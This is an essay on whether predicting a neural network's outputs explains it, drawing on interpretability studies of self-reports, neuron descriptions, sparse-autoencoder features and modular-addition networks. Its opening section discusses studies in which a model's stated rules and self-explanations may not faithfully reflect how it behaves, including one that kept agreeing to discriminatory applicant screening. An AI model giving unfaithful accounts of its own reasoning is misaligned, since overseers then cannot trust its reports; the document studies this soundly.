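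It is hard to rule out that the text merely announces an answer. Hase and Potts told the rewriting model to argue for the answer it gives without the cue, then say that the cue has changed its mind. The simulator can copy the first answer, which is a form of label leakage. The text is still right that the cue affects the answer, since removing the cue changes it. But it is unproven that the model reaches one answer and then defers to the cue. The rewriting model wrote that account knowing both answers. A trained model writes it *before* answering, so the account may have become true, but in that case the training has changed the process it was supposed to reveal.

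Pres and colleagues face a related difficulty, because a rule can become more accurate just by covering less. Their model's original rule was that it would not produce discriminatory content, yet it agreed to screen university applications for minority candidates who might struggle with "traditional values". After training that targeted its rules, it still agreed, but its new rule was only that it would refuse things like recipes for explosives. The new rule is consistent with the model's behavior but doesn't explain it.

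Narrow rules also make one of Pres and colleagues' tests easier. In this test, a second model reads the rule and writes requests that the first model should refuse. The first model refused 36% of these requests before training and 92% after, but the requests written after training included blatantly harmful ones, such as how to engineer a deadly virus. When they trained without enough constraints, the stated rule often became "be safe", which is consistent with almost anything.

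The yes/no answers in the August study are announcements by design, since they give no reasons. They also don't seem to depend on a model's special access to its own workings. Karvonen and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on the same data about Qwen3-8B that Qwen itself was trained on, and Llama predicted Qwen's behaviour as well as Qwen did. The result also held with the models swapped.

In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) give the best evidence that training can connect a report to the process behind an answer. They trained Qwen3-8B to say how its answer would change without a cue, using its behaviour before training as the answer key. Its behaviour shifted during training, even though they penalized such shifts. Where the key and the new behaviour disagreed, the model's explanations matched the new behaviour 79% of the time on exam questions, 82% on moral judgements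 and 63% on refusals, so it was not just repeating the key. Without the penalty, its explanations fitted the old behaviour better.

These figures alone don't show whether the explanations followed the behaviour or the reverse. So Guo and colleagues also taught the model answers to nonsense questions, without any explanations. It then described the effect of removing a cue from those questions with 90.5% accuracy. A model without the nonsense training could predict the first model's behaviour only at chance, so in this case the explanations must have followed the behaviour.

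The researchers also copied internal activity from one prompt into another. When a copy shifted the answer, it tended to shift the explanation in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.89, compared with 0.53 for the model trained without the penalty. This suggests that the explanation and the answer share some of the same computation. But a model could correctly predict what it would say without the cue by working through the question again and ignoring the cue, even if it had no account of why the cue had swayed it.

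## Predicting a network without explaining it

A model can soundly predict its own answer to a question by running the question again, but this doesn't explain why it gives that answer. Koplik spots and the flagpole's shadow gave reasons to doubt Hempel's second sub-thesis, that every adequate prediction is potentially an explanation. The doubt is easier to examine in networks, because researchers can check predictions on as many inputs as they like and then change the network's parts to see what happens.

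### Copies and lookup tables

Engineers often train one network to imitate another, a technique called distillation. Suppose a bank distils its loan network into a second network of the same kind, which gives the same output on every application, including new ones and those the original gets wrong. The copy predicts the original perfectly, so it would pass a forward test with all of Hase and Bansal's controls. But the copy is as opaque as the original, so it doesn't explain why the original refused an applicant.

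The copy resembles AlphaFold2, a Google DeepMind system that predicts protein structures after learning from about 170,000 known ones. In *Put it to the Test*, Boge and Mosig (2025) quote the science writer Philip Ball's remark that AlphaFold2 "doesn't so much solve the protein-folding problem as evade it". They doubt that it explains why proteins fold as they do, because it gives the final shape without the mechanism.

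A bank could also distil its network into a copy that is easier to read, such as a short decision tree. In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez thinks such simplified "surrogate" models are a good way to understand opaque ones. If the network computed exactly income minus twice the debt, that formula would be a perfect copy too. It would score the same as the opaque copy in any test of predictions, but only the formula would help anyone see why the bank refused the loan.

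A lookup table is the extreme case. If incomes run from 0 to 200 and debts from 0 to 100, in whole thousands, a table of the loan model's outputs has 201 × 101 = 20,301 rows. A clerk with this table can predict the model's output for any applicant, and can say what it would have been if the debt had been 10 instead of 15. But unless he spots the pattern, he can't say how debt affects the output in general.

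Hempel could reply that the table contains no law. In a passage that Páez quotes, Hempel denies that laws are just "conveniently telescoped summaries of finite sets of data". The table would then fall outside the D-N schema, but this reply doesn't defend the second sub-thesis as researchers use it. They infer understanding from accurate predictions, and predictions would be equally accurate with the table or the formula.

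In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's. The table lacks explanatory faithfulness because it has no intermediate steps, and a distilled copy may lack it because its steps may differ from the original's. They also connect understanding with compression, as when one formula replaces 20,301 rows. But compression isn't enough for understanding, since a zip file of the table would be shorter and no easier to understand.

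### Models that predict themselves

In *Looking Inward* (2024), Binder, Chua and colleagues trained language models to answer questions about their own hypothetical answers, such as whether the second character would be a vowel. The models predicted their own behaviour better than other models trained on records of that behaviour did, though only on simple tasks.

One way to do this would be to work out the answer internally and then report the property asked about. Similarly, a person can imagine a plate of oysters and reliably predict that she would turn it down, without knowing where her distaste comes from. Her prediction doesn't explain why she would refuse.

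Later results are mixed. In tests by Karvonen and colleagues, another model with the same training predicted a model's behaviour as well as the model itself did. In Guo and colleagues' test with nonsense questions, however, a model without the nonsense training did no better than chance. Perhaps a model's access to itself helps mainly when other models haven't been able to learn the behaviour from examples. A model's correct yes-or-no answer about its own behaviour still doesn't explain that behaviour.

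### Descriptions of single neurons

A neuron is one of a network's small computing units. For each token the network reads, the neuron produces a number, its activation. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller model, and scored each description by prediction:

1. GPT-4 reads excerpts that strongly activate the neuron, with the activation for each token, and writes a short description such as "days of the week".
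2. GPT-4, now acting as the simulator, reads the description and predicts the neuron's activation on each token of a set of excerpts.
3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the actual activations.

This is forward simulation applied to one part of a model. The vast majority of descriptions scored poorly, though over 1,000 scored at least 0.8. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) gives an average score of 0.147 for one layer.

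OpenAI acknowledged in its summary of the work that even high-scoring descriptions are "simply describing a correlation" and leave out how the neuron affects the rest of the network. For example, a neuron that responds to full stops might signal that a capital letter should come next, or it might be counting sentences.

Bills and colleagues did have a score that involved the network's output. They replaced the neuron's activations with the simulator's predictions and measured how much the output changed, compared with using the neuron's average activation throughout:

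```
                      output change with predicted activations
ablation score = 1 -  ----------------------------------------
                      output change with average activation
```

A perfect prediction leaves the output unchanged and gets an ablation score of 1. A table listing the neuron's activation for every token in every excerpt would also score 1. The score gives more weight to errors that affect the output, but it doesn't show what the neuron contributes to that output. Atkinson and Feucht report that the score took a lot of computation, so Bills and colleagues mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute.

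In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested 300 of the descriptions that had scored at least 0.8. On average, the neuron responded to only 64% of the test cases that fitted its description, and the description covered only 50% of the cases in which the neuron was active. The "days of the week" neuron, for instance, responded to "Wednesday" but not to "Thursday", and was also active in a sentence about Philadelphia.

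They attribute the high original scores to test excerpts that rarely expose an overly broad description. Suppose a neuron responds only to "2000", but the description is "the years 2000 and 2001". The test uses five excerpts with high activations and five random ones. If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%, so the false description will nearly always get a perfect score.

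Huang and colleagues then tested whether the neurons had the effects that their descriptions suggested. GPT-2 XL can complete "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. They ran the model on the same sentence with 2000 in place of 2023, recorded a neuron's activation, and copied that value into the run with 2023. If the neuron carries the year, the answer should change to 2001.

They did this for sets of neurons of different sizes, on tasks involving numbers, verbs, times and places. Choosing neurons by their descriptions worked about as well as choosing them at random, except for numbers, where it worked somewhat better. They found no task where changing one neuron changed the model's behaviour.

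This is weaker evidence against the second sub-thesis than it seems. The descriptions had little causal value, but they also predicted activations badly when the researchers tested them properly. Neurons whose activations did track a concept had much larger effects. In the first layer, the 20% of neurons that best tracked a concept accounted for 80% of the total effect. And if hundreds of neurons share a task, changing one may do nothing even if its description is right. A clearer counterexample would be a description that predicts activations well but is wrong about their effect.

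### Good at inputs, poor at effects

Later studies found such cases among the features of sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that represents a model's internal activity as a sum of many features, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers can amplify a feature to see how the model's output changes, which they call steering.

*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that is active mainly on text about business and competition. Amplifying it makes the model write about war. The feature seems to promote the idea of war in commercial settings, as in "trade war" or "bidding war", but someone who had seen only the activating texts would probably say it was about business.

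The researchers compared descriptions based on the texts that activate a feature with descriptions based on the tokens it promotes. To test whether a description captured a feature's effects, they gave a judge model the description and three sets of text, one written with that feature amplified and two with other features amplified. The judge had to pick the matching set, so guessing would succeed a third of the time. Descriptions based on activating texts were usually better at predicting inputs but worse on this test, with differences of up to 15 to 30 percentage points. Combining the two kinds of information generally gave the best results on both.

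*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (Arad, Mueller and Belinkov, 2025) gives each feature two scores. The input score measures how well the feature's associated tokens match the inputs that activate it, and the output score measures how much amplifying the feature promotes those tokens. Features seldom scored high on both. One that responds to the word "primary" had an input score of 0.822 and an output score of almost zero. Amplifying it very strongly made the model write "school" over and over.

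However, "school" naturally follows "primary". The feature apparently made the model continue as if it had just read "primary", so the description "the word 'primary'" gets the cause right. A low output score shows that a feature doesn't make the model *write* the word, but the feature could have other effects.

Autoencoders with more predictable features tend to be better for steering, but the correlation is weak. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained 90 autoencoders and scored each on how well a judge could predict when its features would be active and on how well those features worked for steering. The rank correlation was about 0.30, which means that the autoencoder with the more predictable features was also better for steering in roughly 65% of pairs. The correlation disappeared once the researchers selected the features that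 most affected the model's next token. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) likewise reports that choosing features only by how well their activations correlate with a behaviour is not the best way to control that behaviour.

The gap can be avoided. He, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *SAEExplainer*, trained a model to describe features, rewarding descriptions that led to texts that strongly activated the feature. The table gives results for two layers of Gemma 2 9B on the same kinds of test that Gur-Arieh and colleagues used.

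| Who wrote the descriptions | Input score, first layer tested | Output score, first layer tested | Input score, second layer tested | Output score, second layer tested |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.7 | 62.7 | 70.3 | 57.3 |
| GPT-5 | 77.0 | 63.3 | 86.3 | 64.0 |
| SAEExplainer | 77.3 | 71.0 | 84.3 | 72.3 |

In the first layer, GPT-5's descriptions were over 14 points better than GPT-4o mini's on inputs but less than one point better on outputs. SAEExplainer matched GPT-5 on inputs and beat it on outputs by about 8 points in both layers, although its reward depended only on inputs. One likely reason is that it works from the feature's vector, which determines what the feature adds to the model's activity, whereas the other models saw examples of text that activated the feature.

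### A false account that fits every application

A false account can also predict a whole model perfectly. Suppose the loan application form asks for yearly repayments as well as total debt, and every lender sets yearly repayments at a tenth of the debt. The model still computes income minus twice the debt and approves scores above 20. Someone who says it subtracts twenty times the repayments from income will predict every decision correctly, even though the model doesn't use the repayments.

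| Application | Income | Debt | Repayments | Model's score and output | Prediction from the false account |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | 45 | 15 | 1.5 | 15, refuses | 15, refuses |
| Smaller debt | 45 | 10 | 1.0 | 25, approves | 25, approves |
| Higher income | 60 | 15 | 1.5 | 30, approves | 30, approves |
| Same debt, lower repayments | 45 | 15 | 1.0 | 15, refuses | 25, approves |
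| Smaller debt, same repayments | 45 | 10 | 1.5 | 25, approves | 15, refuses |

In the first three rows, twenty times the repayments always equals twice the debt, so the two accounts give the same predictions. No sample of ordinary applications would expose the mistake, however large or well balanced, and the false account would produce a high simulatability gain. The predictions differ only in the last two rows, where somebody has broken the link between debt and repayments. An applicant who believes the false account might arrange to repay her debt over fifteen years instead of ten, apply again, and get another refusal.

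Changing the inputs is not always enough. Here are two programs that give the same output for every possible application, shown for an income of 45 and a debt of 15:

```
Version A                        Version B
step  = 2 × debt       = 30      step  = income - debt  = 30
score = income - step  = 15      score = step - debt    = 15

Now overwrite "step" with 40:
score = 45 - 40 = 5              score = 40 - 15 = 25
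refuses                          approves
```

An account of version A predicts every output of version B but is wrong about how B works. Someone can detect the error only by changing a value inside the program, much as Huang and colleagues did with neurons.

### Understanding as answering what-if questions

Some philosophers would say that these cases show only that the predictions were too narrow. On Jaakko Kuorikoski and Petri Ylikoski's inferential account, which Páez adapts to AI, people understand something to the extent that they can work out how it would behave under other conditions and how to bring about a result they want. Ylikoski adds that we should judge this by performance, regardless of what goes on in the person's head. On this view, a simulation test with a wide enough range of questions measures understanding directly, and an explanation can add little.

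Three of the four cases fit this account quite well, because the predictions fail on some what-if questions:

- **The lookup table** covers changes to the applicant but not to the model. If the lender raises the passing score from 20 to 30, anyone with the formula can tell that an applicant with a score of 25 will no longer get a loan. The clerk needs a new table.
- **Neuron descriptions** can predict when a neuron or feature is active without showing what would happen if someone changed it.
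- **The repayments account** fails as soon as repayments change without the debt.

Self-prediction is a harder case because a model that could run any question internally might answer a huge range of what-if questions about its own outputs. By Ylikoski's standard, it would understand itself to that extent. A defender could accept this, or reply that the model can't run a version of itself with different weights and so can't answer questions about its own parts. But even if the model understands itself, other people don't gain that understanding from its yes/no answers.

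Páez himself wants more than isolated correct answers. In *The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Páez, 2019), he argues that explainable AI should provide more than knowledge of how a system functions. He later objects that explanations such as "with a debt of 12, the model would have approved you" show people how to change an output but not why it changes. He cites an experiment by van der Waa and colleagues in which such examples did not help people predict a system's advice in new situations. This objection is compatible with the inferential account, since people who had only the examples couldn't answer new what-if questions.

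Kuorikoski and Ylikoski require understanding to rest on true claims, while Páez allows surrogate models that are only "true enough" for their purpose. The repayments account is true enough for a manager who wants to forecast next month's approvals, as long as lenders don't change their terms, but not for the applicant who wants to know whether to renegotiate her debt.

Predicting the effects of interventions therefore closes most of the gap between prediction and explanation. It rules out the repayments account and, if the interventions reach inside the model, distinguishes version A from version B. But the interventions have to be sensible, because turning a feature up far beyond its usual range can put a network into a state it would never otherwise reach. A wrong prediction there may be weak evidence about normal behaviour. Huang and colleagues avoided this problem by copying in values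 that the neuron had when the model processed real sentences.

An oracle could correctly predict the effect of any intervention without explaining it. Its users could learn a great deal, but they would have to know what to ask and would get one answer at a time. Ayonrinde and Jaburi use "explanationless predictions" for what a black box provides when we see only its inputs and outputs. The users could eventually extract all the information in the loan formula from the oracle, but the formula lets them answer new questions themselves. So the second sub-thesis is false for the oracle's predictions. It is much closer to true for people who can predict the effects of many different interventions from a few statements.

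### Tests that separate rival accounts

Boge and Mosig conclude that researchers should turn the outputs of explanation methods into testable claims. They follow Douglas in requiring scientific explanations to yield new predictions. They are mainly interested in using AI to explain the world, for example by finding which features of a tumour matter, but the same standard suits explanations of a model.

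They use the history of scurvy to show why a remedy that works still needs an explanation. James Lind showed in the eighteenth century that lemons cured scurvy, and the British navy later gave sailors a daily ration. For over a century the remedy sometimes failed, and no one knew why. People had boiled the juice, stored it in copper, or replaced Mediterranean lemons with West Indian limes, all of which made it less effective. The rule that citrus juice cures scurvy had predicted well until the juice changed. Scientists identified vitamin C in the 1930s, which explained both the cures and the failures.

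A useful test is one on which rival explanations disagree. Boge and Mosig use a measure of how well a hypothesis H explains a piece of evidence E:

```
                      P(H given E) - P(H given not E)
explanatory power  =  -------------------------------
                      P(H given E) + P(H given not E)
```

Explanatory power runs from −1 to 1. Suppose we consider only the debt account and the repayments account, and think them equally likely at first. Both predict the same output for another ordinary application, so its result leaves them equally likely and gives each a power of 0. We then submit the application with a debt of 15 and repayments of only 1, and the model refuses it. If each account's prediction has a 95% chance of being right when the account is true, the probability of the debt account rises to 0.95. It would have fallen to 0.05 if the model had approved the application.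 The debt account's explanatory power is therefore (0.95 − 0.05) / (0.95 + 0.05) = 0.9, and the repayments account's is −0.9.

One well-chosen application can thus eliminate rivals that thousands of ordinary ones could not, but only if those rivals make a different prediction. If the choice were between version A and version B, which make the same prediction, the refusal would leave both exactly as likely as before.

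## Explaining a network without being able to predict it

If two versions of a loan program always give the same output, an engineer who finds out which one is running learns how it works but gets no better at predicting its decisions. An explanation can also fail to improve predictions because it is too hard to use, because its premises were discovered only after the event, or because the model's output is partly random. The apparent conflict between these cases and the first sub-thesis, that every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction, comes mostly from the tests.

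### Explanations that are too hard to use

Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation*, measured how much harder complexity makes an explanation to use. They wrote sets of rules linking an alien's mood and the weather to the foods it would like, or its symptoms to suitable drugs. They chose aliens so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Participants used the rules to make a recommendation, to check one, or to decide whether changing one fact would alter the alien's satisfaction with a recommendation. The screen showed everything they needed, so an ideal reasoner would have made no mistakes.

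The researchers recruited 900 people for six experiments and kept the 367 who passed the practice questions and did not take too long. Readers took about six seconds longer to answer correctly for each extra concept in the rules, meaning a group of conditions they had to work out first. Each extra line added about one second, though this effect was significant in only one of the two settings. Readers were 8 to 13 seconds faster when the rules spelled out a concept's conditions each time than when the rules gave the concept a name and reused it.

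None of these changes significantly affected accuracy. Lage and colleagues think this is because they told participants to put accuracy before speed. The study therefore shows that longer explanations can take more time to use, not that people predict worse from them. Under a deadline, the extra time would presumably lead to mistakes. People were, however, less accurate on the counterfactual questions than on forward simulation.

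*Rules or Weights?* lets us compare how well people predicted a model with how well they could have predicted it by following the explanations they were given. 340 people predicted how a small neural network would classify wines or mushrooms, each described by six attributes. Another 300 had failed a comprehension check. Some participants worked from a decision tree, some from a table of weights, and the rest from a mixture. The researchers chose cases on which each explanation agreed with the network 90% of the time, so anyone who followed it perfectly would have scored 90%.

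With the tree in view, people scored 78.7% on mushrooms and 74.8% on wines. When they had to remember it, they scored 63.9% on both. Weights were easier to remember, and people did about equally well with or without them in view. But even with the weights in view, they scored only 65.6% on mushrooms. People could have an explanation in view and still score 11 to 24 points below what it made possible. Deeper trees and longer lists of weights made no significant difference, so length alone doesn't explain the shortfall.

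To find out what went wrong, the researchers built a computer model of a reader with an imperfect memory who trades some accuracy for speed. The model, once fitted to the participants, reproduced their average forward accuracy to within about two points. On wines, simulated readers who multiplied and added up the weights scored 48.1%, about the same as guessing, while those who relied on a rough sense of which way each attribute pushed the output scored 73.3%. On mushrooms, where the arithmetic was easier, calculating worked better, scoring 62.7% compared with 52.8% for the rough sense. So the same kind of explanation could be useless or fairly helpful, depending on how the reader used it.

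In their study of feature attributions, Rawshan and colleagues looked at how often people used each strategy. They asked 20 students to think aloud, turned the strategies they heard into computer models, and matched these to the answers of 335 participants. Random guessing best fitted the answers of about 14% of participants. When people saw how important each attribute was, but not which output it favoured, a strategy that ignored the explanation best fitted 22% to 35% of test sessions. In another 3% to 7%, people seemed to treat the importance scores as the attributes' values. These shares are estimates, because the researchers inferred the strategies from patterns of answers.

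An average simulatability score therefore combines results from people who used an explanation with results from people who misused or ignored it. In their work on trained agents, Chen and colleagues add that extra complexity tends to hinder people but can help a machine if it brings more information. The same explanation could then raise one simulator's accuracy and lower another's. The explanation has the same logical consequences for both, so the first sub-thesis stands and only the human test fails.

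### A network that adds

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) worked out in unusual detail how a small network does modular addition, the arithmetic of clocks. On a 12-hour clock, 8 + 6 = 2. Their network added modulo 113, so 100 + 50 gives 150 − 113 = 37. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, and it eventually got nearly all the others right.

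The network represents each number by its position on several circles and adds two numbers by combining rotations. It then gives every possible answer c a score, which is roughly:

```
score(c) = sum over k of  weight_k × cos( 2πk(a + b - c) / 113 )

           k = 14, 35, 41, 42, 52
```

Each k sets how fast one wave rises and falls, so the researchers call these five values the key frequencies. For the right answer, a + b − c is either 0 or 113, so every cosine equals 1, while the waves partly cancel for a wrong answer. The table shows this for 100 + 50, with all the weights set to 1 for simplicity.

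| Possible answer | k = 14 | k = 35 | k = 41 | k = 42 | k = 52 | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 37 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 5.00 |
| 38 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |

With fitted weights, the formula accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's scores. Yet it would earn nothing in a forward test, because anyone who can add already knows what the network will answer. If people predict perfectly with and without the explanation, the plain simulatability gain is zero and the normalized gain is undefined:

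```
                     1 - 1       0
normalized gain  =  -------  =  ---
                     1 - 1       0
```

Balancing the test between the model's right and wrong answers, as Hase and Bansal did, wouldn't help, because a network that makes no mistakes has no wrong answers to include. Real participants would make some arithmetic mistakes, so an experimenter would still get a score, but it would mostly measure whether the explanation helped them add.

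This case doesn't contradict the first sub-thesis either. The formula implies that the network will answer 37, so someone could have used it to predict that answer. The only reason it doesn't raise the score is that people can make the same prediction more easily without it, and Hempel never required an explanation to improve on what people already know.

The explanation does lead to new predictions about what happens when someone removes parts of the network's computation, and knowing how to add doesn't help anyone make those predictions.

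| What the researchers removed from the scores | Prediction from the explanation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The five key frequencies | The network stops working | Performance fell to chance |
| Every other frequency | Little or no harm | The network's error, already tiny, fell by 70% |

Predictions of this kind can also distinguish two networks that give the same answers. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks to add modulo 59 and found that they used different methods. Some add the numbers as angles on a circle, like moving a clock hand forward. Others take the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle and find which pizza-like slice of the disc it falls in.

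With only one circle, the pizza method cannot distinguish the sums of different pairs of opposite numbers. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the first pair adds up to 8 and the second to 10. Networks that use this method compensate by combining several circles. When the researchers left a pizza network with only one, its overall accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it got everything wrong at certain differences between the two inputs. A clock network's accuracy did not depend on the difference. Each explanation had correctly predicted its network's pattern.

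These explanations still have gaps. When only one circle was left, the clock network's scores varied with the sum of the inputs. Zhong and colleagues had not expected this and could only conjecture why. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) adds that Zhong and colleagues checked one step of the pizza method by listing a layer's outputs for every possible input, without showing how the layer produces them, so that part of the explanation is in effect a lookup table. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that such networks share a single abstract algorithm, but a description that fits both kinds of network can't by itself predict where only one of them will fail.

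### Errors explained afterwards

Nanda and colleagues could not predict grokking, a sharp, late rise in their network's accuracy on pairs outside its training examples. For thousands of passes through the data, the network had got its training examples right and most other pairs wrong. The researchers found that the network first memorizes its examples, then gradually builds the rotation mechanism, and finally discards what it memorized. Accuracy on other pairs jumps only in the final stage, long after the mechanism has begun to form.

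"Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability" says it has no general way to predict when the jump in test accuracy will come. One of its measures tracks how well the network would do partway through training if it used only the five key frequencies, which were identified by studying the finished network. The explanation therefore depends partly on hindsight, much like the explanations Hempel called self-evidencing.

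People often explain a network's mistakes in this way too. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, describes a classifier that seemed good at telling wolves from huskies until LIME showed that it was relying on snow. The wolves in its training pictures happened to go with snowy backgrounds. Suppose the classifier now labels a husky in the snow as a wolf. The explanation is roughly this:

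```
C1   The picture shows a husky in the snow.
L    The classifier labels animals in the snow "wolf".
-------------------------------------------------------
E    The classifier labelled this husky "wolf".
```

Before the mistake, people could see that C1 was true, but nobody knew L, so they would have predicted "husky". The missing premise here is the model's own rule, rather than a fact about the patient as in Hempel's skin cancer example. His defence still works, because anyone who had known L could have predicted the mistake. The first sub-thesis therefore holds, even though people would have failed a prediction test before the diagnosis.

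A network's mistake is also easier to investigate than a bridge's collapse, because engineers can't make the same bridge collapse again but can run the same network on as many versions of a picture as they like. LIME does this by greying out parts of the picture and recording the outputs. The evidence for L then comes from many outputs besides the mistake, so the explanation is no longer self-evidencing. The rule also predicts what the classifier will do with the next husky in the snow. In the study by Colin and colleagues, heatmaps did help people predict the outputs of a husky classifier that relied on backgrounds. Someone who noticed all the snow in the training pictures might even have predicted the mistake.

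Some diagnoses are too vague to support predictions. "The background misled the network" may be true, but it would fit almost any mistake about a picture that has a background. It helps an engineer predict what the network will do with the next picture no more than "your debt was too high" helps an applicant predict the decision for a debt of 13.

### Sampled answers

Language models raise the problem of improbable events again, because they often choose their answers partly by chance. Like the addition network, a language model gives a score to each possible output. Software then converts the scores into probabilities and draws one output:

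```
                        e^(score of x)
probability of x  =  --------------------
                      sum of e^(score)
                      over all outputs
```

Suppose the only outputs are "approve" and "refuse", and "approve" scores 0.85 higher. Since e^0.85 is about 2.34, the model approves with a probability of 2.34/3.34, or 70%. If it happens to refuse, the scores gave that refusal a probability of only 30%. That is too low for the scores to explain the refusal on Hempel's view, but not on Salmon's.

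However, this kind of chance usually differs from the decay of a radon atom, because computers typically draw from a pseudorandom number generator, whose starting value, called the seed, determines every draw. If we add the seed to the model's weights and the prompt, and the computer repeats its arithmetic exactly, the premises entail the refusal, so even the strict form of the first sub-thesis holds.

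But the seed only explains why this run ended in a refusal when another run with the same prompt ended in an approval. An explanation of why the model approves more often than it refuses doesn't require the seed, and it lets us predict that about 670 to 730 of 1,000 runs will very probably be approvals.

The first sub-thesis therefore holds when we explain the 70% rate, and when we explain a single answer from premises that include the seed. If we leave out the seed and still accept that the odds explain an unlikely refusal, Hempel's high-probability version fails, and we can require only that an explanation give the correct odds.

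A human test that counts only correct answers fails here, because it can't tell someone who knows the odds from someone who wrongly thinks approval is certain. To tell them apart, the experimenter can ask for probabilities and average the squared errors, counting an approval as 1 and a refusal as 0:

```
Says 100%:   0.7 × 0²   + 0.3 × 1²    =  0.30
Says 70%:    0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7²  =  0.21
```

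A lower score is better, so the person who knows the odds now gets credit for it.

### Rough predictions

People can sometimes see roughly how a system will behave without being able to work out exactly what it will do. The philosophers de Regt and Dieks (2003), in *A Contextual Approach to Scientific Understanding*, call a theory intelligible to scientists if they can recognize its characteristic qualitative consequences without exact calculation. Intelligibility depends on the context, and above all on the scientists' skills, according to a review of de Regt's later book, *Understanding Scientific Understanding*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. De Regt (2015), in *Scientific understanding*, describes understanding as the ability to use a theory to generate predictions of a system's behaviour.

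The explanation of grokking does well by this standard. We can't use it to predict when the jump will come, but if the network discards its memorized answers because training penalizes large weights, we would expect no jump without such a penalty. Nanda and colleagues found that their networks did not grok without this penalty or a similar constraint. The rough judgements about wine also meet the standard, and simulated readers who made them predicted better than those who tried to calculate.

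De Regt and Dieks would disagree with Hempel about a large network's raw weights. The weights support a potential prediction in Hempel's sense, but they are not intelligible by de Regt and Dieks's criterion, because nobody can see even the rough consequences of billions of numbers without calculating. So when readers can't use an explanation, there is reason to blame the explanation as well as the test. An explanation can be adequate in Hempel's sense and still be a bad one to give to a particular person.

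But the criterion is too easy to meet to be a good test of an explanation. An applicant who hears "your debt was too high" can conclude that less debt would help. If she hears the false account based on yearly repayments, she can just as easily conclude that lower repayments would help, and she will be wrong. De Regt accepts that understanding does not require a true theory. His crucial condition is intelligibility, which idealized and even fictional models can meet. We still have to check whether the predictions come true.

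Fleisher keeps that check while allowing explanations to be partly false. He defends methods such as LIME against the objection that they only produce rationalizations. LIME describes a network as if it computed a simple weighted sum, which it doesn't, and the sum sometimes differs from the network's output. Fleisher replies that scientists use such models all the time. The ideal gas law falsely treats gas molecules as if they did not interact, but its predictions are roughly right in many conditions, and leaving out the interactions shows that they matter little in those conditions.

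Fleisher thinks that accepting an explanation and being able to use its information about causes is enough for understanding. He thinks we should judge LIME's simplified models as we judge scientific ones, partly by their predictive power. This is a weaker predictive requirement, because the predictions may be approximate and, for a method like LIME, need to hold only for cases similar to the one explained.

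Fleisher concedes that current methods may not often meet this standard. LIME and SHAP, for instance, can disagree about which features mattered most. *Rules or Weights?* also reports poor results on a counterfactual task, in which participants had to change one attribute of a wine so that the network's output changed. They succeeded only 43.6% of the time after learning from weights and 26.8% after learning from trees. The readers were partly responsible, since the computer model suggests that people who had trees often just repeated an earlier change. But simulated readers did better when they changed the attribute well beyond the point where the explanation implied that the output would change. The researchers infer that the explanations and the network put the boundary between the two classes in quite different places.

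A simplified explanation can therefore match a network on 90% of ordinary cases and still be wrong about many cases near the boundary. Those cases matter most to a refused applicant who wants to know what small change would get her the loan. Fleisher defends LIME partly because it focuses on such small changes. LIME may do better here than the trees and weights in the study because it fits a separate sum around each case, while each tree or set of weights had to cover every case.

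De Regt and Dieks's criterion and Fleisher's standards together support a weaker requirement than Hempel's. Under this requirement, a good explanation should let a suitably skilled reader predict, at least roughly, how the network's behaviour would change if something the explanation cites changed. The accounts of the addition network, the snow and the 70% approval rate all meet this requirement, but "The background misled the network" does not, because it doesn't identify anything specific to change.

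The requirement is only useful if people say in advance which changes an explanation covers. Otherwise, they could defend almost any explanation by finding something it happens to predict. Physicists know the conditions under which the ideal gas law works well. But researchers have to find the limits of a simplified explanation of a network by testing it on changed inputs, including ones close to those limits.
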